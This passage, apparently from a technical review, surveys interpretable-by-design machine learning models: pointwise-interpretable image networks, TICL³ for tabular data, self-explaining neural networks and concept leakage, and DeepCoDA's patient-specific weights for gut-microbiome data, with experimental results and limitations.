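- **Robust:** the map does not depend on context, so it stays the same if the litter box disappears.
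- **Sufficient:** the highlighted pixels are enough to recover the prediction.

The design guarantees alignment because the score is a sum of the displayed terms. Whether a map has the other three properties depends on how the network computed its coefficients, and determining that requires experiments.

### Accurate predictions from random-looking maps

The main experiment used ToyShapes, a set of artificial images divided into quarters, each of which may contain a square, a triangle or a circle. The network has to decide whether an image contains at least one triangle. The shapes vary in size and shade, and 25% of them are outlines. Since the images are artificial, the correct map is known exactly.

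Lobet and Chiaromonte trained 30 networks of each variant, each time with new images and starting weights. They kept a network only if it classified at least 98% of the validation images correctly. To score the maps, they multiplied the average coefficient on triangle pixels by one minus the average coefficient on all other pixels. A map with coefficients of 0.9 on the triangles and 0.2 elsewhere scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A map with the same coefficient everywhere can score at most 0.25.

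One variant had a decoder too simple to represent spatial structure. Its predictions were accurate, but its maps looked random and scored close to chance. The maps were still aligned, because the network multiplied them by the pixels and added up the products.

This is possible because the score depends only on the total. If all pixels are equally bright, a map with 100 coefficients of 1 gives the same score wherever those 100 pixels lie. The encoder can detect whether there is a triangle, and the decoder then only has to make the total large or small. The score can therefore be an exact sum over familiar features without the coefficients showing how the network found the triangle.

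The standard variant has a convolutional decoder, which enlarges a coarse grid step by step so that neighbouring pixels are computed from the same local information. Its maps highlighted the triangles, which supports the claim that a good decoder makes meaningful maps much more likely. Lobet and Chiaromonte go further and conclude that such a decoder forces the network to build meaningful maps in order to predict accurately. However, the formula still allows a network to highlight a square to signal a triangle somewhere else.

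They also tried replacing the pixel values with ones, so that the score is a + b²·Σ π_i(x). In an earlier version of the paper, Lobet and Chiaromonte justify this for cases in which pixel values are of little use in predicting the answer, as with cats whose fur can be any colour. The maps were almost as good, though slightly less consistent from one network to the next. In this variant the coefficients are the contributions, and the sum includes no known features because the pixels serve only as locations.

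### Improving the maps

Three additions to the training made the maps better. One was ensembling: Lobet and Chiaromonte averaged ten networks, which reduces errors that the individual maps don't share. The result is as easy to read as a single network, because the average of ten sums is another sum of the same form, with averaged coefficients and intercept. Ensembles are usually harder to read than the models they combine, as with a random forest built from hundreds of decision trees.

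Recursive feedback deals with robustness and sufficiency. The network multiplies the image by its map, which darkens everything the map ignores, and processes the result as if it were a new image. Training then penalises the difference between the two maps:

‖π(x) − π(π(x)·x)‖

If the network had relied on a litter box to find the cat, the box would be missing from the second image and the map would change. This checks how the network chose the coefficients, but only for information that the map hides. Networks trained with the feedback lost much less accuracy on their own filtered images than the standard variant did, and ensembles also did well.

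The largest improvement came from supervising the maps. In addition to 800 class labels, the networks received correct maps for 25 images, about 3% of the training examples, and their own maps became nearly perfect. But this supervision teaches a network to produce the maps that people expect, so if experts supplied biased or incomplete maps, the explanations would be equally flawed. Even an accurate map doesn't show which parts of the image the encoder used to produce it.

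Lobet and Chiaromonte compared all the variants with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that uses gradients to turn a classifier's internal activity into a heat map. The raw maps from every variant except the one with the simple decoder beat Grad-CAM's. Once they turned each map into black and white at the best possible threshold, the standard variant fell behind Grad-CAM, feedback and ensembling brought the maps level with it, and only supervision put them clearly ahead. Finding the best threshold requires correct maps, which are rarely available in practice. When users have to guess the threshold, the new networks have an advantage because a wider range of thresholds gives very good maps. The new networks took about twice as long to train as an ordinary classifier but produced explanations almost instantly.

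More informative labels also helped. In a test on satellite images of floods, one network was trained only on the number of flooded pixels in each image, while another with the same encoder and decoder was trained on hand-drawn maps. The network trained on counts found 80% of the water, compared with 90% for the other, and outlined dry land about as well. A count is a stricter target than a yes-or-no label because the map's total has to match the flooded area instead of just being large or small.

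### Coefficients fitted to similar cases

Before neural networks, statisticians estimated varying coefficients by fitting a regression to similar cases. TICL³, the method in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026), takes the same approach but uses a large neural network to determine which cases are similar. The network is TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model already trained on many datasets. Given a new table with known outcomes, it can predict the outcome of another row in one pass, without further training.

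For a table of patients, TICL³ works as follows:

1. The foundation model predicts a probability for every patient in the training data, without access to that patient's own outcome. It also produces an internal representation of each patient.
2. A shared linear model learns to reproduce these probabilities for all patients as well as it can.
3. For a new patient, the method finds the 400 training patients with the most similar representations and gives the closest ones the most weight.
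4. A local linear model learns to correct the errors that the shared model makes on those 400 patients.
5. The coefficients of the two linear models add up to the new patient's coefficients, and so do the intercepts.

Both fits penalise large coefficients and set small ones to exactly zero, but they don't penalise the intercepts. The method measures each feature's contribution relative to the average patient, as SHAP does. For example, if the shared coefficient for walking distance is −0.03 per 100 metres and the local correction is −0.05, the combined coefficient is −0.08. For a patient who walks 300 metres when the average is 400, the contribution is (3 − 4) × (−0.08) = 0.08. The method then clips the scores to between 0 and 1 and rescales them to add up to 1, so the contributions explain the score before these steps, not the final probability.

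The local fit resembles LIME's, but LIME keeps the black box's prediction, whereas TICL³ replaces it with the linear model's. A poor approximation therefore makes TICL³'s prediction worse, which accuracy tests can detect.

### Accuracy and cost of TICL³

Eisenberg and colleagues compared accuracy in 386 evaluations from four collections of classification datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows each. TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model. It was more accurate than CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, in 266 of the 386 evaluations.

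| Collection | Foundation model | TICL³ | CatBoost | Additive model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69 datasets) | 87.2% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0% | 81.7% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

The additive model here leaves out interactions. On tables of this size, models whose coefficients vary by case are almost as accurate as the best black box and several points more accurate than models with fixed coefficients.

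TICL³ took 27 milliseconds to produce a prediction and its explanation together. LIME needed 14.6 seconds to explain the same prediction, and a version of SHAP needed 53.7 seconds. These two had to rerun the whole procedure, including a new local fit, for every altered copy of the input, so the comparison exaggerates how slow they are for other models. Explainers that learn in advance were as fast as TICL³ but first needed 41 to 105 seconds of preparation per dataset. On CC-18, TICL³ took 6.8 seconds to predict a batch, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single copy of the foundation model. Using 30 similar cases instead of 400 cut this to 1.5 seconds and raised accuracy by half a point. But in a separate test on ten datasets, using fewer similar cases made the explanations worse, in that removing the top-ranked features lowered the predicted probability less consistently.

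### Finding the right features

Eisenberg and colleagues tested whether the coefficients identify the right features on four artificial tasks in which the relevant features are known and vary from case to case. In one task, the outcome depends on the product of two features if another feature is negative, and on the squares of four others otherwise. Each method could select as many features as were relevant. The score is 1 if it selects exactly those features and 0 if it selects none of them.

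TICL³ averaged 0.54, the highest among the models with built-in explanations. The next best, MAPLE, averaged 0.49. It also fits a local linear model but finds similar cases with a random forest. However, all four post-hoc methods, applied to the foundation model, beat TICL³ on every task. LIME averaged 0.71 and the others between 0.60 and 0.65. Eisenberg and colleagues do not treat the post-hoc methods as direct competitors, because post-hoc scores don't determine any prediction. That distinction is fair for someone auditing a model, but the post-hoc methods did better here for a biologist looking for risk genes, which is one of the uses they mention.

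The eleventh feature shows why a relevant feature can disappear from the explanation. It determines which rule applies, so the foundation model may select only cases to which the same rule applies. Among those cases the feature makes no difference, and its coefficient can shrink towards zero. Similarly, if the 400 similar patients all come from the new patient's hospital ward, the local model cannot learn any effect of the ward, even though the ward determined which patients it learned from. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions do not reveal how a feature affected the representation, the choice of similar cases or the fitted coefficients, and that a coefficient of zero does not mean the prediction is independent of the feature.

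### Predictions from the intercept alone

The intercept matters even more in TICL³ than in contextual networks. If the local model sets all its coefficients to zero, its intercept is the shared model's weighted average error on the similar cases. The method can then improve a prediction by finding the right similar cases, without attributing the improvement to any feature.

A faster version fits up to 64 local models in advance and mixes the eight closest to each new case. For the predicted class, every coefficient was zero in 73.3% of the artificial cases and 43.8% of the real ones. Predictions for those cases vary only through the intercepts and the choice of local models. Yet this version was 85.5% accurate on CC-18, compared with 85.6% for the main version. A model can therefore lose many of its explanations with almost no loss of accuracy. Eisenberg and colleagues treat the faster version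 as a quicker way to predict, not as an equally good way to explain.

In the main version, the shared model fills this gap. On the same ten datasets, the local model alone reached 90.2% accuracy but gave a nonzero explanation for only 68% of cases. Adding the shared model produced an explanation for every case, with 89.9% accuracy, but the shared model alone was only 76.1% accurate. In some cases, then, the visible contributions may come mainly from the shared coefficients, while the local intercept supplies the correction that makes the prediction accurate.

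### What can influence the coefficients

| Design | What can influence the coefficients | Limits on the coefficients | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual network, Uganda | Satellite images only | Mixtures of 16 linear models | Varies by case |
| Contextual network, photographs | The whole photograph | Mixtures of linear models | Varies by case |
| Pointwise-interpretable network | The whole image | Between 0 and 1 on ToyShapes, shaped by the decoder | Fixed |
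| TICL³ | The whole record and the training cases with their outcomes | Penalty on large and small coefficients | Varies by case |

Several related designs also let the whole input influence every coefficient. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the parameters of another model. Al-Shedivat and colleagues consider hypernetworks in general unsuitable for interpretation, but one that outputs a linear model is essentially a contextual network without the dictionary. Gated sparse linear models, as Eisenberg and colleagues describe them, are more restricted. A gating network selects a few features for each case, and each coefficient is a value shared across cases multiplied by the gate for that case. If the gates lie between 0 and 1, they can shrink a coefficient or set it to zero, but they can't reverse its sign. A doctor could therefore check the signs once for all patients, but could not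 check why a gate opened.

B-cos networks have no separate part that computes coefficients. Ji and colleagues group them with designs in which the coefficients are a product of terms from all the layers, much like the slopes of a ReLU network without biases. Lobet and Chiaromonte accept that B-cos networks can be written as a weighted sum of pixels, but object that the pixels enter the calculation in the first layer rather than in a final, visible step.

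Other networks output contributions directly, without coefficients. Some, such as SASANet and SHAPNet, build in the rules that define Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP computes. ShapPFN, a tabular foundation model, outputs one contribution per feature and adds them up. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect how such a contribution depends on the feature's value, whereas a coefficient at least separates the value from its weight.

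Of these designs, only the contextual network in the Uganda study keeps the weighted features from influencing their own coefficients, which required two separate sources of data. A hospital could similarly compute coefficients from X-ray images and apply them to laboratory results. If the data come from a single table, the designer would have to reserve some columns for the context, and the model could not then represent interactions among the remaining columns.

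## When the weighted features are themselves learned

Designs with known features work because someone has already decided what to measure. A photograph contains only pixels, which make poor units of explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that pixel-based explanations are noisy, react to changes too faint for people to notice, and can change when every pixel shifts by the same amount, even though the picture still shows the same thing. Even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and a coefficient for each would be far too many to read.

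The network can instead learn a few larger features itself. Readers then get a short list of concepts, but they have to work out what each one means.

### How the network learns concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want learned concepts to have three properties, and they use a different technique for each:

- **Fidelity:** the concepts should preserve the relevant information in the image. The concept encoder and its decoder therefore form an autoencoder, which compresses the image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. If the encoder discards too much, the rebuilt image looks wrong.
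- **Diversity:** a few concepts that don't overlap should be enough to describe an image. Training therefore favours sparse values, meaning that most concepts are close to zero for any one image.
- **Grounding:** people should be able to understand each concept. The explanation therefore shows its prototypes, the few training images in which the concept has its highest values.

None of these techniques guarantees the property it aims for. A conference reviewer of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's paper objected that the autoencoder would need detailed knowledge of which features people can interpret, since otherwise the learned features might be no clearer than the pixels. An ordinary reconstruction error compares pixels, so the thickness of the pen affects it far more than the small gap at the top that separates a 4 from a 9. Sparsity doesn't ensure separate concepts either, because two concepts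 can both be zero for most images and still respond to the same 7s.

### Reading one explanation

In one of the 2018 experiments, the network had only five concepts for all ten digits, so it had to group digits by features they share. Suppose it classifies an image as a 7. Two of the concepts below come from the published example, but the numbers are invented:

| Concept | Prototypes | Value | Coefficient for "7" | Contribution |
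|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 3 | Mostly 7s | 0.9 | 40 | 36 |
| Concept 4 | Mostly stylised 2s | 0.2 | −30 | −6 |
| The other three | | | | 5 |
| **Score for "7"** | | | | **35** |

The network answers "7" if none of the other nine digits has a higher score.

In the published example, concept 3 strongly supported the predictions for two different images. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that it "seems to be associated with diagonal strokes", which both images contain. Concept 4 was also relevant to the second prediction but counted against the first.

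The network supplies the values and the prototypes, but the name "diagonal strokes" is a person's guess. If the prototypes are mostly 7s, concept 3 could just as well measure how much an image looks like a 7. In that case, using concept 3 to explain why an image was classified as a 7 would only repeat the answer, whereas a diagonal stroke would be a reason for it. A developer could test the guess by checking whether concept 3 is also high for a slanted 1.

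The choice of prototypes also assumes that high values are the meaningful ones. If the encoder can output negative values, a network could reverse the signs of a concept and its coefficients without changing any contribution. The images that had the lowest values would then become the prototypes, and a person would probably give the concept a different name.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the concepts mostly captured dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. When the network classified a deer as a ship, the explanation suggested that a blue background had counted against "deer". Colours are easy to recognise in a row of prototypes, but a doctor looking for tumours would need much more specific concepts.

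Other models that explain images through prototypes have the same difficulty. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) note that a single prototype can refer to different real-world concepts. According to the survey *This looks like what?* (2025), researchers don't yet regard models that compare parts of images with prototypes as a valuable alternative to post-hoc methods.

### Attempts to reproduce the concepts

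Other researchers have found the accuracy of the 2018 networks much easier to reproduce than their explanations. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the replication that rarely produced good explanations, also tests a variational autoencoder, which represents each image by a small range of possible values instead of a single point, so that similar values usually decode to similar images. It reports that the resulting explanations were easier to interpret.

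*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post about another re-implementation, reports similar problems on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The ordinary autoencoder seemed to leave gaps between usable concept values, and adding noise to these values before decoding produced worse digits than it did in a variational version. This version first learns the style of an image, such as the rotation of a digit, so that the concepts don't have to store it. Its accuracy was comparable and its concept values varied more smoothly, but it was not clearly better at keeping the concepts separate.

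*Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME* is a course paper by Gandini and Genoni at the University of Trento. Their self-explaining network reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, but they concluded that it did not provide meaningful explanations. They judged LIME and another post-hoc method, Integrated Gradients, more faithful and easier to interpret. Their comparison was mostly qualitative, and it is not fully independent evidence because they built on the code of the earlier replication.

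The published summaries of these projects don't compare concepts from separate training runs, so it is unclear whether a second network trained on the same digits would also learn a concept for diagonal strokes. There is reason to doubt it, because a decoder can rebuild an image equally well from two concepts or from their sum and difference. Only the sparsity penalty and the rest of the training loss can favour one version over the other.

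Learned concepts can be fairly repeatable in other systems. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) describes a method that learns 1,280 concepts from a network that predicts deaths among hospital patients. The researchers trained the method with three random seeds and matched concepts across runs. In 77% of the matched pairs, the two concepts shared at least two of their three clinical variables, compared with 1.2% by chance. However, every run used the same underlying network, whereas a self-explaining network learns its concepts and coefficients together from the start.

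### Small changes that alter the concepts

A concept with clear prototypes can still have unreliable values. Zheng and colleagues, who made the concepts of a 9 resemble those of a 2, used a self-explaining network with 12 concepts for handwritten digits. For an image x with label y and a target image x_t of a different digit, they searched for an altered image x* that minimises

‖h(x*) − h(x_t)‖ + λ·L_y(f(x*), y)

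The first term moves the concept values towards the target's, and the second discourages changes to the predicted digit. No pixel could change by more than 0.3, a common limit for these images, whose brightness usually runs from 0 to 1.

Zheng and colleagues then compared distances between concept values across the whole test set. An unaltered image was normally much closer to its nearest neighbour of the same digit than to any image of a different digit. After the attack, images were typically closer to an image of a different digit than unaltered images were to their nearest neighbour of the same digit. This result is stronger than it looks, because the attack used only 100 random target images, while the comparison without the attack searched the full test set. They report the spread of distances but no success rate, so it is unclear how many images resist the attack.

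PrototypeDL, a related model with fixed coefficients and 15 learned prototypes, was also attacked. The image of a 2 that ended up closest to a 0 started at a distance of 0.23 from a prototype of a 2 and 1.10 from a prototype of a 0. After the attack, those distances were 1.29 and 0.94. Nearly all test images were closer to prototypes of the correct digit than to those of any other digit before the attack. Afterwards, the distances to correct and incorrect prototypes had almost the same distribution.

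Stable coefficients can't prevent this, because an explanation consists of both coefficients and concept values. The 2018 stability measure can make an explanation look more stable when its concepts are unstable, since it divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts. If the coefficients change by 0.1 and the concepts by 0.01, the ratio is 10. If the concepts change by 1 instead, the ratio falls to 0.1, so the measure rates the explanation as a hundred times more stable even though it has changed more.

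Zheng and colleagues expected the coefficients for the altered 9 to become like those for a 2, but they hardly changed, probably because the coefficient network's input is the pixels, which still look like a 9, rather than the concept values. The model therefore combined concepts close to those of a 2 with the coefficients of a 9, and predicted 9. In this case, the coefficients seem to have contained much of the information about which digit it was.

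Anyone can tell a 9 from a 2, but Zheng and colleagues warn that in cancer detection the correct explanation is not obvious, so a doctor might not notice a wrong one. They suggest training on altered images or adding a penalty that stops the concepts from changing faster than the input. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* also argues that the concept encoder itself has to be stable.

### When a concept contains more than its name

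Experts could settle the meaning of the concepts by labelling them in the training images. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict named concepts from an image, such as bone spurs in an X-ray, and then predict the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. The first stage learns from expert labels, so the predicted value for "bone spurs" should reflect only bone spurs. But it can also contain other information about the image, which is known as concept leakage.

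In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage using 36,369 knee X-rays that experts had labelled for ten concepts. They trained networks that could use only one concept at a time and compared their predictions with those made from the experts' label for that concept. Without leakage, a network should predict no better than the label does.

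| Training | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages together | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| First stage, then second stage on its predictions | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Each stage separately | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Expert labels instead of predictions | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

When both stages were trained together, a single concept was almost as useful as all ten. The value that was supposed to represent that concept must therefore have contained information about arthritis severity that the experts' label did not.

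Margeloiu and colleagues also examined which parts of bird photographs influenced each concept. "Wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg colour" didn't depend on the legs. They caution that the post-hoc methods they used may not suit this task. The labelling may also explain these results. Every bird of a species had the same labels, so a network could predict the wing pattern by recognising the species from its head.

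Training the stages one after the other doesn't eliminate leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so the correct labels could not help tell odd digits from even ones. But a second network that received only the predicted probabilities of these concepts told odd from even correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

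This is possible because the probabilities are graded. One image might have a 2% chance of being a 4 and another 0.1%, depending on how closely they resemble a 4. Both are unlikely to be a 4, but the second network can use the difference in probability as information about each digit's shape.

Mahinpei and colleagues then used concepts with no meaning at all. They drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and defined each concept by the side on which an image fell. The task was again to tell odd from even digits:

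| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with graded values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts are relevant. Rounding the concept values to yes or no reduces the leakage, but even then, a model using 100 meaningless concepts predicted correctly 78% of the time.

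Leakage also distorts how important each concept appears. In an artificial task, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the network had named concepts for only two of them. When these two facts agree, they settle the answer; when they disagree, it depends on the third. Accuracy from the two facts alone therefore can't exceed 75%. The network exceeded 90% because its two concept values also contained information about the third fact, which made one of the named concepts seem more important than it was. Adding an unnamed concept didn't solve the problem, because it didn't reliably learn the missing fact. In a separate experiment, making the concepts uncorrelated didn't stop leakage, since uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

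These findings are troubling for the 2018 networks because their concepts have graded values and no expert labels, and their encoder trains together with the rest of the model. The reconstruction term also trains the encoder to preserve as much of the image as possible in the concepts. The value of "diagonal strokes" may therefore also reflect pen thickness or the digit's slant, and the explanation would then wrongly attribute their effects to diagonal strokes.

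### Measuring and reducing leakage

Researchers now distinguish two kinds of leakage. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines task leakage as occurring when the input contains information about the answer that the concepts do not. It describes this as sometimes useful, since it can keep a model accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. It describes concept leakage, where one concept contains information about another, as always undesirable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) goes further, defending leakage in its title.

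*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage with two scores, one for extra information about the answer and one for information about other concepts. The scores strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts. This makes sense because a doctor who changes "bone spurs" from 0.7 to 1 also erases any other information the 0.7 carried, and the prediction may get worse.

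Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that a value can predict its concept well and still contain much other information. As a remedy, they add a training penalty that pushes each value to keep only the information relevant to its own concept, and they report that the concepts became easier to interpret. But the penalty needs concepts defined in advance. A 2018 network has no predefined concepts, so nothing would determine what is relevant, and the penalty would also work against the reconstruction term.

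Mahinpei and colleagues also see leakage as a way to check the chosen concepts. If graded values predict the answer much better than yes-or-no values, the concepts are probably incomplete or irrelevant, and experts can look for better ones.

### Whether clear concepts need varying coefficients

Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that if a network did learn clear concepts without leakage, varying the coefficients would be "unnecessary, if not questionable". People could then read the fixed weighted sum at the end of an ordinary classifier.

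The same concept can matter differently in different cases. A diagonal stroke suggests a 7 if there is a straight bar above it, but a 2 if there is a curve above it and a bar below. A model with fixed coefficients would need extra concepts for such combinations, such as "diagonal stroke under a straight bar". Varying coefficients keep the list of concepts short, but the reader can't see the rule that sets them.

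A developer can test whether a network needs input-dependent coefficients by keeping its learned concepts, replacing the coefficient network with coefficients that are the same for every input, and training only those. If accuracy barely falls, the varying coefficients were unnecessary. A large fall is harder to interpret, because the concepts may interact or the coefficient network may have been using parts of the image that the concepts leave out.

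## Patient-specific weights for gut bacteria data

A network can learn its own features and still let people see what they mean. DeepCoDA, which predicts disease from gut bacteria, learns formulas that compare named species, so anyone can look up what goes into each feature. Its coefficient network receives only the values of these formulas, so it can't use any information the features leave out.

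Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) designed DeepCoDA for precision medicine, which aims to fit prevention and treatment to the individual. They think a model in this field must at least justify its conclusion about each patient. DeepCoDA's coefficients, which they call patient-specific weights, are meant to provide that justification.

### Why sequencing yields only proportions

Laboratories measure gut bacteria by sequencing the DNA in a stool sample. Gloor, Macklaim and colleagues (2017), in *Microbiome Datasets Are Compositional*, compare a sequencing machine to an area with a fixed number of slots for animals. Ladybugs can normally move into an area without affecting the tigers there, but if every slot is full, each new ladybug has to displace a tiger or another ladybug. The machine's capacity is also limited, so its count for one species depends on the counts for all the others and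 shows only that species' share of the total. Statisticians call such data compositional.

Quinn and colleagues give an example of three species with abundances of 4, 10 and 6, which make up 20%, 50% and 30% of the total. If the third species doubles to 12 while the other two stay the same, the shares of those two fall to 15% and 38%. A researcher who had only the shares might conclude that both species had declined.

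The total also differs between real patients. *Fecal microbial load is a major determinant of gut microbiome variation* (Nishijima, Stankevic and colleagues, 2025) links Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, the two main inflammatory bowel diseases, to fewer bacteria per gram of stool. Bacteroides, a group of bacteria, seems to increase in Crohn's disease if researchers look only at shares, but absolute measurements show a drop in the total number of bacteria, according to a conference summary, *Methods in Nutrition & Gut Microbiome Research*.

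Researchers often try to recover absolute amounts by normalising the data. Quinn and colleagues object that this depends on untestable assumptions, such as that the amounts of most species stay the same.

### An unchanged bacterium with a large coefficient

Quinn and colleagues simulated 1,000 guts containing four types of bacteria to find out how proportions affect coefficients, since a simulation provides the absolute amounts as well as the proportions. Overgrowth of bacteria 2, 3 and 4 causes a disease, while bacterium 1 is equally abundant in sick and healthy guts.

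They then fitted a logistic regression that penalises large coefficients. With the absolute amounts, bacterium 1 had a coefficient of zero, as it should. With the shares, it had a large coefficient, and the coefficients of the bacteria that cause the disease fell to zero.

For example, suppose a healthy gut holds 10 units of each of four bacteria, and a sick gut holds 10 units of bacterium 1 and 30 of each of the others. Bacterium 1's share falls 15 points, from 25% to 10%, while the share of each of the others rises only 5 points, from 25% to 30%. Bacterium 1 is therefore the clearest sign of disease in the data, even though its amount is the same in both guts.

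The regression can predict perfectly from this share, and its explanation is faithful because the model uses bacterium 1. But a doctor who read the explanation as a description of the gut might try to restore a bacterium that had never declined.

A second simulation imitated a mutation that makes a cell produce far more of 90% of its gene transcripts. The coefficients swapped in the same way as in the first simulation. Normalising these data on the assumption that most transcripts stay the same would make the problem worse, because most of them change.

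### How log-contrasts avoid the problem

A log-contrast is a weighted sum of logarithms of abundances, in which the weights add up to zero. For three species, one example is

½·log a + ½·log b − log c = log(√(ab)/c)

It compares a and b together with c, and has the same value for absolute amounts and for shares:

| | a | b | c | log(√(ab)/c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute amounts | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0.05 |
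| Shares | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Absolute amounts after c doubles | 4 | 10 | 12 | −0.64 |
| Shares after c doubles | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.46 | −0.64 |

Dividing every abundance by the total T subtracts log T from every logarithm, so the log-contrast changes by −(½ + ½ − 1)·log T, which is zero. Species that don't appear in a log-contrast don't affect it, so it also stays the same if the laboratory fails to detect some of them.

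A log-contrast can't show which species changed. A drop from 0.05 to −0.64 could mean that c doubled or that a and b both halved. Zeros are also a problem, because zero has no logarithm and sequencing often finds no trace of a species. Quinn and colleagues replace zeros with a very small number. The choice of number matters, because using 0.00001 instead of 0.0001 lowers the logarithm by 2.3.

Log-contrasts also don't rule out an indirect influence of the total number of bacteria. Nishijima and colleagues trained a model to predict the number of bacteria per gram from the shares alone, and its predictions correlated at 0.56 with measurements from a separate group of people. When they adjusted for predicted totals in a collection of 34,539 samples, most links between species and diseases became statistically weaker. A log-contrast can thus describe the balance between species correctly but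 predict disease mainly because that balance accompanies a low total, which is closely related to how fast food passes through the gut.

### From bacteria to a prediction

DeepCoDA makes a prediction in three steps:

1. It takes the logarithm of each bacterium's share, log x_d, and computes five log-contrasts in parallel, z_b = β_0b + Σ β_db·log x_d. The weights β_db and the constant β_0b are the same for every patient.
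2. A coefficient network with one hidden layer of 16 units reads the five values and outputs five coefficients, w_1 to w_5.
3. The model multiplies and adds: score = w_1·z_1 + … + w_5·z_5. A positive score predicts disease.

Training adjusts all the parts together. The loss combines the squared prediction error with two penalties. One pushes the weights in each log-contrast to add up to zero, and the other pushes individual weights towards zero so that the model uses fewer bacteria. Because the first penalty doesn't force the sum to be exactly zero, the learned features are only approximately log-contrasts.

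The score has no separate intercept, but the constants β_0b have a similar effect. Because z_b includes the constant β_0b, multiplying z_b by its coefficient w_b adds w_b·β_0b to the score. This term varies between patients, like the intercept of a contextual network, but a reader can't see it separately because it is included in the log-contrast's contribution.

Quinn and colleagues left out the gradient-matching penalty and kept the coefficient network small, which leaves fewer parameters to learn and fewer settings to tune when data are scarce. With 16 hidden units, the network has only about 180 parameters.

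A small network can't produce very complicated coefficients, but training doesn't force them to match the slopes. Two hidden units are enough to reproduce the earlier z² example, where the coefficient is half the true slope.

### Accuracy on 25 datasets

Quinn and colleagues tested DeepCoDA on 25 datasets. Most describe bacteria from the gut or other parts of the body, and three describe tumour samples. The median dataset had 220 samples and 885 features, which left too few samples to set any aside for tuning. They therefore used 13 datasets to choose the settings and kept those settings fixed for the other 12. Five log-contrasts and a fairly weak penalty on the weights worked well. The two groups overlap slightly, because two of the 12 datasets come from the same study of Crohn's disease as one of the 13.

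For each dataset, they made 20 random splits, training on 90% of the samples and testing on the rest. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They compared DeepCoDA with logistic regression and random forests, which received either the plain shares or one of three kinds of log-ratios.

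DeepCoDA was about as accurate as these simpler models. Quinn and colleagues were not surprised by this, since they had only hundreds of samples, and they aimed to explain predictions for individual patients rather than to improve accuracy.

Gordon-Rodriguez, Quinn and Cunningham (2022), in *Data Augmentation for Compositional Data*, later used the same 12 datasets with 20 new splits, this time training on 80% of the samples. They compared DeepCoDA with random forests and XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees:

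| Task | DeepCoDA | Random forest | XGBoost | DeepCoDA with artificial samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crohn's disease (ileum) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

For diabetes, DeepCoDA did slightly worse than guessing. It would still have produced five contributions for each patient that added up exactly to the score, so a tidy explanation doesn't mean the prediction is accurate.

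The last column shows the results after Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues added artificial training samples. They made each sample by combining some of the bacteria from one person with the rest from another person in the same class, then rescaling the shares to add up to 1. This also helped the other methods, bringing random forests to 0.79 and XGBoost to 0.80. With more training data of this kind, DeepCoDA seems able to match the best alternatives.

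Quinn and colleagues also trained DeepCoDA without the coefficient network, and the same settings worked well with and without it. This is close to the test of replacing varying coefficients with fixed ones, except that they also retrained the log-contrasts. With five fixed coefficients, the contributions would still differ between patients because their log-contrast values differ, so a model can explain individual predictions without varying its coefficients.

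### Two patients

The worked example uses data from *Gut microbiome structure and metabolic activity in inflammatory bowel disease* (Franzosa, Sirota-Madi and colleagues, 2019), which studied 155 people in Boston and 65 in the Netherlands. Of these 220 people, 164 had an inflammatory bowel disease and 56 did not. DeepCoDA received the shares of 153 kinds of bacteria.

Quinn and colleagues picked two people at random and published the contributions for both. For patient 13, they also published the values of the log-contrasts, so dividing each contribution by its value recovers the coefficients:

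| Log-contrast | Patient 13: value | Patient 13: coefficient | Patient 13: contribution | Patient 26: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
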